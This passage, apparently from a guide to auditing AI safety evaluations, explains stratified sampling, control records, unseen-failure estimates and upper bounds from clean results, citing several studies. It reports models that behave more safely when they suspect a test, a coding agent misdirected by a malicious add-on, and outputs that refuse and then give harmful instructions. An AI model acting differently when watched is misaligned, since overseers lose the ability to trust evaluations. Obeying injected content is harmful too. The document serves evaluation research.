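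Shared prompts also matter if the team wants to draw conclusions about requests outside the test set. The result might change with different prompts, and collecting more responses to the same prompts does little to show by how much. Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses to each prompt from every model and calculated many of their intervals by *bootstrapping* prompts, which means repeatedly drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to each, and recalculating the result. In one check, they labelled 1,200 responses to just 100 prompts to measure how much more closely two models' weaknesses matched if the models came from the same pretraining run. The difference in correlation was 0.156, but the interval was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

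Records can also share a source, such as a software project or a template for disguising requests. In another part of their study, Yang, Qin and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's performance on 100 pairs of coding tasks from ten software projects. It scored 10 points higher on the benchmark tasks than on similar tasks outside the benchmark. The 95% interval for this difference ran from −3 to +23 points when they resampled individual pairs, and from −13 to +33 when they resampled projects first and then pairs within each project. A safety team whose adversarial prompts all come from five templates should expect its interval to widen similarly if it wants to estimate how the system would handle a sixth template.

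## Testing whether the audit only finds known failures

In the running example, about half of the estimated failures lie outside the high-risk strata. The risk rule therefore misses many failures, but these could all be types that the safety team had listed before the audit. To test whether the audit only finds known failures, the team has to look at both where the reviewers found failures and what types they found.

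### Four possible outcomes

| Failures found in | What this supports | What else could explain it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strata | The rule misses some failures | False alarms among the controls | Reread the control failures, then sort them by type and cell |
| High-risk strata only | The rule marks most failures | Reviewers recognise only known types, or read too few controls | Check whether reviewers caught planted failures of unlisted types, and read more controls |
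| Controls only | The warning signs do not predict failures | The company has already fixed the known types, or a program attached the marks to the wrong records | Apply the rule to a few records by hand, and update the list |
| Neither | Failures are rare | Prompts never arrived, the parser dropped answers, or reviewers missed failures | Check delivery, parsing and planted failures before drawing a conclusion |

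Finding failures only in the high-risk strata does not by itself show that the rule is good. A good rule would produce this result by leaving few failures among the controls, but so would reviewers who recognise only known types. If 2% of the unmarked records contained an unlisted type of failure, the 360 controls would include about seven such records, and reviewers who did not recognise the type would pass them all.

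The planted failures written by someone who had not seen the list help distinguish between these explanations. If reviewers recognise 60% of unlisted failures, the chance that they would report none among the 360 controls is about 1%. If they recognise 10%, the chance is 49%.

A review form can cause the same problem, even with random controls. Dhuri's worksheet included a random fifth of the main test's unflagged steps. But in the first pass he answered questions only about flagged behaviours, so reading the unflagged steps could not reveal what the text-matching rule had missed.

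If failures appear only among the controls, the list may be out of date. If the company fixed the listed failure modes before the evaluation, the rule would keep marking records that resemble the old failures and leave new types unmarked. The team would then need a new list that includes the types found among the controls.

### Three questions about the running example

The running example has failures in both strata. The team now has three questions to answer, each with its own comparison or count.

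| Question | How to answer it | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule discriminate? | Compare the failure rates of marked and unmarked records | 30% and 1.7% |
| Does the rule miss known types? | Count the control failures of known types, then weight them | 4 found, about 127 estimated |
| Are there types nobody had listed? | Count the distinct types, in any stratum, that are not on the list | 2 |

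All 90 high-risk failures are of known types. Four of the six control failures are too. In those four, the system opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful instructions. All four come from one cell, deployment C with adversarial prompts that it should refuse.

The other two control failures are new. In one, deployment B refused to write harmful instructions but corrected the errors in a draft the user supplied. In the other, deployment A appeared to help with a harmless request but answered a different question, which amounts to a needless refusal. Both prompts were adversarial.

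The rule discriminates well overall, but it may not in every cell. If reviewers found failures in five of the 25 marked records from the deployment C cell, the failure rates there would be 20% for marked records and 13% for controls. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the rule might be useless in that cell.

Adding the 127 missed failures of known types to the 180 in the high-risk strata gives 307, so the rule marked about 59% of the known-type failures. Because the estimate of 127 is based on only four failures, the true share could be from about 36% to 84%.

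The team can look up the warning-sign scores of the four failures to find out why the rule missed them. The rule marks only 50 records per cell, so in a cell with many failures, some will fall just below the cut-off. Marking more records would catch those. If the four records show no warning signs, marking more records would not help much. The team then has to look for another cause, such as a parser that cut the answers short before the rule scored them.

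The concentration in one cell also needs explaining. Suppose that each of the six control failures was equally likely to fall in any of the 12 cells. The chance that a particular cell receives at least four of them is:

15 × (1/12)⁴ × (11/12)² + 6 × (1/12)⁵ × (11/12) + (1/12)⁶ ≈ 0.063%

The cluster could have appeared in any of the 12 cells, and two cells cannot both receive four of six failures. The chance of a cluster somewhere is therefore 12 times the chance for one particular cell, or 0.76%.

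Assuming an even spread probably understates the chance of a cluster this large, because adversarial prompts usually cause more failures than plain ones. If the six failures could fall only in the six adversarial cells, that chance would be 5.2%. The team also noticed the cluster after seeing the results, and might equally have noticed one in a topic or expected-answer class. It should therefore read new records before blaming deployment C. Reading another 60 controls from the cell would take five hours. They would contain about eight failures at the rate seen there so far, but probably none at the rate in the other 11 cells (2 in 330).

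### An audit with two kinds of control

The expert audit by Liu, Qiao and colleagues addresses all three questions, though for a benchmark's answer key rather than a safety evaluation. The benchmark tests *text-to-SQL* systems, which turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. It has 508 questions, each with a reference query. Software runs both queries on several versions of a database and accepts the system's query only if the results match.

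A faulty reference query can make the software reject a correct answer. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals, so the query returns nothing.

Four models answered the questions. The software accepted every answer to 305 questions. For the other 203, an AI model read each rejected answer and labelled the likely reason it was rejected. It flagged 73 of these questions for a suspected faulty reference query and left 130 unflagged. Two experts then reviewed all 73 flagged questions, a random 40 of the unflagged ones, and a random 40 of the 305 with no rejected answers.

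| Group | Questions | Reviewed | Faulty | Fault rate | 95% interval | Estimated faulty in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 | 54.8% | 42.7% to 66.5% | 40 |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 | 20.0% | 9.1% to 35.6% | 26 |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20.4% | 23 |
| Whole benchmark, weighted | 508 | 153 | 51 | 17.5% | 12.2% to 22.8% | 89 |

The experts, both database engineers, reviewed the questions in shuffled order. For each question, they saw its text, the structure of the database and the reference query, which they had to run instead of judging it by eye. They did not see any model's answer, because the never-examined questions have no rejected answers, so showing a rejected answer would have revealed which group a question belonged to.

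The researchers committed to a decision rule before either expert labelled a question. The flag would count as supported if the fault rate among flagged questions was at least 40% and at least 25 percentage points higher than among examined questions that were not flagged. A difference under 10 points would refute it, and the researchers would then withdraw their interpretation of the flagged cases. Anything in between would count as partial support.

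The difference was 34.8 points, so the rule returned "supported". The project lead settled the 13 questions on which the experts disagreed, which could have introduced bias. However, using either expert's labels alone would have given the same result, with differences of 36.2 and 27.7 points. The test is also weaker because the experts knew the hypothesis and work in the same laboratory as the researchers.

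The audit needed two kinds of control because the questions the software rejected were already more likely to be faulty. Comparing the flagged questions only with the never-examined ones would have given a difference of 47.3 points, but part of that would have come from the software's rejections rather than from the AI model's ability to pick out faulty references among the questions it examined. Measuring that ability requires comparing the flagged questions with the 130 that the model examined and did not flag.

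But those 130 questions cannot represent the whole benchmark. If the researchers had applied their 20.0% fault rate to all 435 unflagged questions, they would have estimated that 25% of the benchmark was faulty, not the weighted figure of 17.5%. They calculated the weighted figure after seeing the results, and about three-quarters of its variance comes from the never-examined group. For the same reason, records that a risk rule cannot score, such as empty outputs, need their own stratum.

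By these estimates, the AI model flagged 40 of about 89 faulty references, or 45%. The model had read each rejected answer twice, the second time without access to its first verdict. Experts confirmed 91.2% of the 34 flags on which both readings agreed without doubt, but only nine of the other 39, or 23%. That is only slightly above the 20.0% fault rate among examined questions without a flag. Nearly all of the flag's ability to distinguish faulty references from sound ones therefore came from the 34 clear cases. A safety team with a graded risk score could look for the same pattern.

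In the audit, 15 of the 51 faulty references fitted none of the eight fault types already named. This was despite the experts' instructions, which gave examples of fault types that the AI model had found and may have steered the experts towards those types.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

Since the 360 controls in the running example contain two unlisted types, the other unmarked records may contain more. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives a rough idea of how often reviewers would meet them:

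chance that the next record shows an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / records reviewed

The team treats every type on its list as already seen, so only the two new types count. The estimate is 2 / 360, or 0.56%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

This works because each of the 360 controls can be treated as a new record and compared with the other 359. Only two show a failure type that is neither on the list nor among the other 359, so the next random record should show an unseen type about as often. The estimate is slightly too high on average because this calculation describes a sample of 359 rather than 360. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records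 reviewed. If the estimate is right, about 61 of the 11,040 unmarked records that nobody has read contain a type of failure that the team has neither listed nor found.

The estimate assumes that reviewers draw records independently from one population. The controls come close to this, but they represent only the unmarked records in this evaluation. The chance could be quite different for marked records or for requests users send after release. Reviewers also have to recognise failures and sort them into types consistently. Types they cannot recognise are never counted, so the estimate will be too low if such types are common.

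With so few cases, chance alone can change the estimate a great deal. If samples of this size contained an average of two types seen only once, about 14% would contain none and about 5% would contain five or more. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that the ratio of the estimate to the true value may never settle near 1, even as the sample grows, unless the distribution of types meets certain conditions.

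In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model the same question 15 times and sorted the replies into six meanings, three of which appeared once. The estimated chance of a new meaning was 3 / 15, or 20%, close to the 21% they had assumed as the true value. The estimate would have been 27% with one more meaning that appeared once, and 13% with one fewer. They propose a correction that moves unstable estimates towards 50%. With their settings, it would raise the 0.56% in the running example to 0.64% at most, so it cannot replace an upper limit.

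*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate such a limit that stays valid even if the team checks the result after every record and stops when it looks good enough. A team that did this with an ordinary 95% limit would tend to stop after a lucky run.

Their method works like a series of bets. To test whether the chance of an unseen type could be as high as *u*, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that it is lower. After each record, the capital is multiplied by one of two factors:

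no unseen type: 1 + *λu*

an unseen type: 1 + *λ*(*u* − 1)

Here *λ* is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the chance were *u* or more, the bets would not favour the gambler, and the capital would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the team can rule out *u*.

The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, but a simpler version with one fixed bet size is also valid. With *λ* set to 0.5 in advance, the 358 controls without a new type and the two with one give these results:

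- For *u* = 3%: 1.015³⁵⁸ × 0.515² ≈ 55, so the team can rule out 3%.
- For *u* = 2%: 1.01³⁵⁸ × 0.51² ≈ 9, so the team cannot rule out 2%.

The limit lies at about 2.4%, more than four times the Good–Turing estimate. An older kind of limit adds a fixed margin to the estimate:

upper limit = types seen once / *n* + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4 / 0.05) / *n*)

For the running example, this gives 27%, which is useless because the team already has a tighter bound. The exact interval for the control failure rate ends at 3.6%, and that rate includes records with unseen types of failure.

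Auditing a system that fails in many ways takes far more records. Li, Hays and colleagues tested their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which software had sorted the failures into 538 types. They simulated audits by drawing sessions at random. With correct failure labels, an audit needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of an unseen type was below 10%. When an automatic judge did much of the labelling, one version of the method needed only 896 correct labels but had to run 8,943 sessions.

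### Deciding what counts as a new type

The count of new types depends on how finely the team divides them. If the reviewers classed both correcting a harmful draft and answering the wrong question as "misleading about whether it helped", they would have one type seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate would then fall from 0.56% to zero, although the records had not changed.

Li, Hays and colleagues suggest a more practical definition, in which a failure is new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, use this idea to look for gaps in three safety benchmarks for AI agents that use tools. Their method, SafeAudit, has three steps:

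1. A language model reads each test case in a benchmark and writes a safety rule that would prevent the failure. A program selects a small set of rules that together make the agent safe on every case, and a person removes duplicates.
2. A language model invents new test cases. It lists sequences of tool calls, works out where each could go wrong, and writes user requests that would lead there.
3. The researchers add the safety rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and drop each new case once the agent handles it safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of new cases that remain unsafe at the end.

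In one case, a user asked an agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another one, which may have been malicious.

The researchers generated 500 cases for each of 12 simulated environments, such as email and travel booking, and tested three models. With GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered rate ranged from 12.8% to 78.0%. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. This is true of the average across the 36 combinations of model and environment, which was about 31%, but 17 combinations had rates below 20%, including all 12 from the AgentHarm benchmark.

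These rates do not show how often agents fail in use, because the new cases are not a random sample. The language model that generated them had instructions to discard patterns that simple rules would block, which raises the uncovered rate. The rate also depends on the agent. Across five environments, it was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. A case can therefore remain unsafe because no safety rule covers it or because the agent fails to apply a rule that does. The choice of judge also affects the rate. In the email environment, replacing the judge with GPT-4.1 lowered the rate for GPT-4o-mini from 56.4% to 45.8%.

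Chen and colleagues checked separately whether the remaining failures were of new types. GPT-5-mini classified each case by how the fault arose (for example, the agent relied on outdated information), at which stage it occurred, and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. A case counted as new if the benchmark had no match for that combination of all three. In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases were new. This result is better evidence of unlisted failure types than the uncovered rate is, though it depends on a language model's judgement of which cases match.

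The safety team could test its two new failure types the same way. It would add an instruction against each known failure mode to the system prompt, then run each of the two failing prompts several times. If deployment B still corrected the harmful draft, the existing fixes would not cover that failure, and the team would have a practical reason to list it separately.

The team would also need to check that the added instructions did not simply make the system less helpful. Chen and colleagues gave agents 25 harmless tasks in each of four environments and found that the safety rules lowered the success rate by about five points on average.

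### Why the controls cannot prove that the list is complete

One confirmed failure of an unlisted type is enough to reject the claim that the evaluation contains only known types. The running example has two candidates, so the team can reject the claim if at least one is confirmed when they reread the control failures.

It is harder to tell whether unlisted failure types are common enough to matter. Two failures in 360 controls give a rate of 0.56%, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 2.0%, or about 8 to 227 unmarked records. If the team had decided beforehand that a 1% rate would matter, the controls would not show whether the true rate was above or below it.

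No sample of 360 could show that the list is complete. A failure type that occurs in five of the 11,400 unmarked records has only a 15% chance of appearing among the controls. If there were 14 such types, the team would expect to find about two of them, which is what it found. It would also expect to find about two failures if there were only two unlisted types, each in about 30 records. The controls cannot distinguish the first case, in which the team has missed 12 types, from the second, in which it has missed none.

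Chao's lower bound estimates the smallest likely number of unseen types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes it among the methods for estimating what a sample has missed. The formula squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. The team cannot use this version because it saw no unlisted type twice. Even when the formula can be used, the result can be far below the true number. In the example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, it gives 2.25 unseen meanings, but their model of the remaining replies contains 21.

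Reading all 12,000 records would remove the sampling problem but would not prove that the list of failure types is complete. The reviewers might not recognise some types, and the test prompts might never provoke others. For example, the records can't show whether the assistant would correct a harmful draft if no prompt asks it to. Generating new cases, as SafeAudit does, can reach such failures, but the generator can also miss some. In two environments, Chen and colleagues found that the uncovered rate rose as they added cases and then levelled off. This may mean only that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases, and the researchers do not claim to have found every unsafe pattern.

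## What zero failures in a high-risk stratum shows

In a second version of the running example, the reviewers read the same number of records but find no failures in either the 300 from the high-risk strata or the 360 controls. The safety team now has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

### The highest failure rate that a clean sample allows

By the detection formula, a random sample of *n* records is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the failure rate is *p*. For 300 marked records, that is 22% at a failure rate of 0.5%, 4.9% at 1% and 0.2% at 2%. The *95% upper bound* is the rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of exactly 5%:

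(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 records this gives a bound of 0.99%. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean records | Exact bound | 3/*n* | Exact bound if reviewers recognise 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
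| 25 | 11.3% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% | 1.24% |
| 360 | 0.83% | 0.83% | 1.04% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

The last column is the exact bound divided by 0.8, because if reviewers recognise 80% of failures, a clean sample limits only the rate of recognised failures, which is 0.8 × *p*. If reviewers recognised only 56% of failures, the low end of the interval from 20 planted failures, the bound for 300 records would be 1.8%.

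The 1.0% bound applies to future runs, in which the same deployments are given new prompts like the marked ones. The bound for the 600 existing records is lower because the team has already read half of them. If four of the 600 contained a failure, a random half would contain none of them about 6% of the time. With five, that falls to about 3%. The team can therefore rule out five failures but not four, which is 0.67% of the 600. With 80% sensitivity, it can't rule out five either.

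If the team read all 600 and found nothing, no recognisable failures would remain in the existing records, but the bound for future runs would still be 0.5%. Claims about the accuracy of this evaluation's results should be based on the bound for existing records, and claims about how the system will behave should be based on the bound for future runs.

The pooled bound is a poor guide to the failure rate in any one cell. A cell with 25 clean records could still have a failure rate as high as 11% in future runs. Up to four of its 50 existing marked records could contain failures. The team has to allow for the same number across all 600, so every remaining failure could be in one cell.

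*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks a coding agent's actions when a malicious add-on tries to misdirect it. A judge model labelled each attack as successful or failed, and people then checked an equal number of each. They overturned some of the "successful" labels but none of the "failed" ones. The paper warns against concluding that the error rate for "failed" labels is zero.

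The paper reports percentages, not counts. The check of the final evaluation covered 18.0% of cases, which would fit 100 of 555 (111 test attacks under five set-ups), or 50 with each label. If so, and if the sample was random, up to 5.8% of the attacks labelled as failed could have succeeded. Such misses matter most when the guard is working. In one set of guarded tests, the judge labelled 10.4% of attacks as successful. If 5.8% of the rest had also succeeded, the true rate would be about five points higher, while correcting the judge's known false alarms would lower the rate by less than half a point. According to the paper, errors in the audited samples overstate attack success, but the audit can't establish this for the guarded runs as a whole.

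### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound does not say how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. Kaur measures this by comparing a higher rate, which would be unacceptable, with a lower one, which would be acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

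Multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours the lower rate.

Kaur applies this to a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The probability of a clean result is 59.4% if the harm rate is 0.1% and 77.1% if it is 0.05%, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% probability. A lower comparison rate would not help much, because the ratio would still be 0.59 even against a system that never fails.

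Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. A benchmark's most reassuring result is zero failures, so the limit on reassurance is the likelihood ratio for zero failures at the largest sample size the budget allows. Summarising or relabelling the same responses can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the system.

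Whether a clean result can be strong enough depends on the failure rate in question. Write *τ* for the likelihood ratio that the evaluators require, *N* for the most prompts they can afford and *r* for the lower rate divided by the higher one. The boundary is roughly:

smallest rate that a clean result can address ≈ −ln(*τ*) / (*N* × (1 − *r*))

Above this rate, some affordable number of clean prompts is enough. Below it, no affordable number is, and the evaluators need another kind of evidence. With 100,000 prompts, a required ratio of 0.5 and a lower rate half the higher one, the boundary is 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. Kaur's figures for the number of clean prompts needed also compare each rate with half of itself:

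| Required change in the odds | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divide by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How much a clean result must lower the odds that the model is unsafe depends on how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the safe and unsafe failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the clean result would have to divide those odds by at least 100 to justify deployment.

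For the 300 marked records in the running example, the boundary for halving the odds is about 0.46%. The clean result strongly favours a failure rate of 1% over 2%, since it is only 0.05 times as likely at 2%, but it barely favours 0.1% over 0.2%, since it is 0.74 times as likely at 0.2%.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two rates being compared is about 0.13%. Below that, one failure is stronger evidence, and above it the clean result is stronger. At 1%, Kaur calculates that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, but both results then favour the lower rate of 0.5%, because a 1% rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts. A single reproduced failure does show that the system can produce the harmful output, which a clean result can't rule out.

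Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, instead test the rate against a single threshold. They ask how many independent trials are enough to conclude that a model shows a capability less often than the threshold. If the capability never appears, an exact test at the 5% level supports that conclusion when the upper bound is below the threshold. A clean set of 520 prompts would pass at a threshold of 1%, but a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts. They report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability were too small for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

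Passing such a test can be weaker evidence than it sounds. The 300 marked records just pass at a threshold of 1%, but the likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.5% is still 0.22, because a clean sample would also be fairly unusual at 0.5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. The safety team has the same problem with its 12 cells. If every cell had a failure rate of 11.3% among its marked records, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one sample of 25 had no failures. A team that planned to report a bound for whichever cells came out clean should therefore use a stricter standard. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 12 raises each cell's bound to about 20%. If all 12 samples are clean, the team can say without this correction that every cell is below 11.3%, because any cell above that rate would have had a failure in its sample at least 95%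 of the time.

### When the records are not independent

Kaur's formula and the threshold test both assume independent trials, so the bound depends on what counts as a trial. The tool-misuse experiment in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* had 10,200 records from 180 distinct requests on 15 tasks. If every record had been clean, the bound would have been 0.03% counting records, 1.7% counting distinct requests and 18% counting tasks. The 0.03% would have been meaningless because the repeats were identical. The 18% would be right for new tasks if all requests on the same task succeeded or failed together.

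In most evaluations, the records are neither fully independent nor exact repeats. Suppose the 300 marked records came from 12 templates for disguising a request, with 25 records each. If each template has its own failure rate and the correlation between records from the same template is 0.1, the bound for new templates is 2.0%, twice the original figure. If records from the same template always share the same result, the bound is 22%. The quicker sample-size adjustment described earlier for repeated runs gives 3.3% for a correlation of 0.1. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

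The bound of four failures in the 600 existing records relies only on the random draw, so it does not require independence. The same is true of the variance formula for the weighted estimate.

Reports do not always say what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The share of prompts that led to such a response has a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

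### Whether clean marked records clear the rest

If the team had read only the 300 marked records and found no failures, this would support a conclusion about the other records only if marked records fail more often. The strength of that conclusion would depend on how much more often they fail.

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they need to show that a country is free of a disease without testing every herd. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a method based on *scenario trees*. The first branches divide the animals or herds into groups with different risks. The next give the probability that a member of each group is infected if the disease is present at a chosen overall rate, called the *design prevalence*. The last give the probability that a test detects the infection. Multiplying the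 probabilities along the branches gives the chance that testing one herd would reveal the disease, which is then used to calculate the chance that the whole survey would reveal it.

The *relative risk* is the infection rate in the high-risk group divided by the rate in the low-risk group. With 5% of records marked, an overall failure rate of *P* and a relative risk of *R*, the rate among marked records is:

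marked rate = *P* × *R* / (0.05 × *R* + 0.95)

The table applies this to a design prevalence of 0.2%, assuming reviewers recognise every failure. The last column divides the 0.99% bound from the clean result by the relative risk.

| Assumed relative risk | Marked failure rate if 0.2% of all records fail | Chance that 300 marked records include a failure | Failures still possible among 11,400 unmarked records |
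|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9% | 99.7% | 6 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 92% | 23 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 45% | 113 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 26% | 227 |

The same 300 clean records could therefore be nearly conclusive or almost worthless, depending on the relative risk. The figure of 18 comes from the first version of the example, in which reviewers found failures in both groups. In the second version they found none, so the team can't estimate the relative risk from its own data. It would have to borrow a figure from an earlier evaluation, and that figure might not apply to a newer model.

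Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011), in *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, show how much an assumed relative risk can reduce the number of samples a survey needs. They designed surveys of Swiss cattle farms for two diseases, each with a 99% chance of detecting infection if 0.2% of herds had it. For infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, a respiratory disease, an ordinary random survey needed 2,259 farms. The new design needed 1,241, with 1,158 chosen at random and 83 from the highest-risk groups. By their calculations, the 83 targeted farms together had the same 90% chance of detecting the disease as the 1,158 random ones.

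That calculation relied on expert opinion. Fifteen specialists received a questionnaire asking how much each risk factor, such as importing cattle, raised a farm's risk. For most factors, the most likely value was a fourfold increase, with a range from two to six. Because these guesses might be wrong, Blickenstorfer and colleagues kept the large random sample, which would still give a 90% chance of detection if the risk factors were useless. They also checked the factors against three farms that had outbreaks in 2009, and all three had at least one risk factor. But so did about 60% of Swiss farms, so three farms chosen at random would all have had at least one about 22% of the time. One outbreak farm had four factors, which is much rarer and so better evidence.

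Current guidance on plant pest surveys, written for the European Food Safety Authority, has the same requirement. In *Update of general guidelines for statistically sound and risk-based surveys*, Lázaro, Parnell and colleagues (2025) explain that surveyors can use a risk factor only if they know both its relative risk and the share of the population it applies to. The safety team knows the share exactly but doesn't know the relative risk exactly.

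The controls in the running example correspond to the random farms. Using them requires no assumption about the risk rule, but a clean result is compatible with more failures. If none of the 360 controls is a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.83%. That allows about 94 failures among the 11,400 unmarked records, or about 118 if reviewers recognise 80% of failures. In a single cell, 30 clean controls allow about 90 failures among 950 unmarked records.

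The team should not add the 94 possible failures among the unmarked records to the four among the marked records, because missing both sets would be less likely than missing either one alone. The total for the whole evaluation is also about 94 possible failures, or 0.8%, all of them in the unmarked records.

### Five explanations for a clean result

The bounds describe how high a failure rate chance could have hidden, but they do not cover a test that would have come out clean whatever the system did. Kaur's likelihood ratio can show this difference if it uses the probability that the whole procedure reports a failure instead of the system's failure rate. If a run would report a failure 90% of the time with an unsafe system and 10% of the time with a safe one, a single clean run gives an unsafe-to-safe ratio of 0.11. If a faulty parser hides every failure, both systems always look clean,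 and the ratio is still 1 after 100,000 runs.

| Explanation | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| The system is safe | The controls are clean too, reviewers catch planted failures, a less safe system fails the same inputs, and the result holds when the prompts look like ordinary use |
| The risk rule is wrong | The rule does not mark failures that an earlier random sample found, or failures turn up among the controls |
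| The instruments are blind | The parser, judge or reviewers miss planted failures |
| The test inputs are weak | A system known to be unsafe passes them as well |
| The system behaves differently when it recognises a test | The same requests cause more failures when they look like ordinary use |

Clean controls alone can't distinguish a safe system from instruments that miss failures or inputs too weak to trigger them, because all three would produce clean controls. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

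To test the risk rule, the team needs failures that someone found without using the rule. If random controls from an earlier evaluation contained 20 failures and the rule would mark only one of them, it does no better at catching failures than marking 5% of records at random. Failures from the list of known modes would be a poor test, because the team used that list to write the rule.

The team can test the inputs by running them on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the problem. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the problem in them. A model with its safety training removed may give harmful help whether or not a prompt disguises the request, so its failures show that the requests are harmful but not that the disguises work. An earlier release that refused the plain requests but complied with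 the disguised ones would be a better reference for the adversarial cells.

Effective test inputs can also differ from those the system will receive in use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. Evaluators cannot infer a limit on failures in use from a clean benchmark result unless they can justify an assumption that links the two. The comparison covers ordinary use, so it does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

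### Systems that recognise a test

The last explanation is harder to check, because a system may recognise a test without showing it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by giving them 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking whether each came from a test. Its metric, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

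These scores show that the models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act differently because of it. How test-like a transcript seemed also depended on which model wrote it, a confound that accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests language models that control simulated robots, provides some evidence on how models behave when they suspect a test. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those in which it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

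This pattern would make a clean result less reassuring, but it does not prove that suspicion caused the safer behaviour. An obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. The paper finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it then guessed that it was expected to pour and did so.

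Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models that found small effects at most. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic test in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios designed to elicit them. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so the safety team can't apply a correction from another evaluation.

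Searching the system's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* very rarely found such remarks and notes that models may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Suppose the system recognises 80% of the marked prompts as tests and never fails on those. Then only about 60 of the 300 clean records show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the bound on its failure rate in those cases is about 5%, not 1.0%. If it recognises every prompt, the records give no bound for such cases, and reading more records of the same kind would not help.

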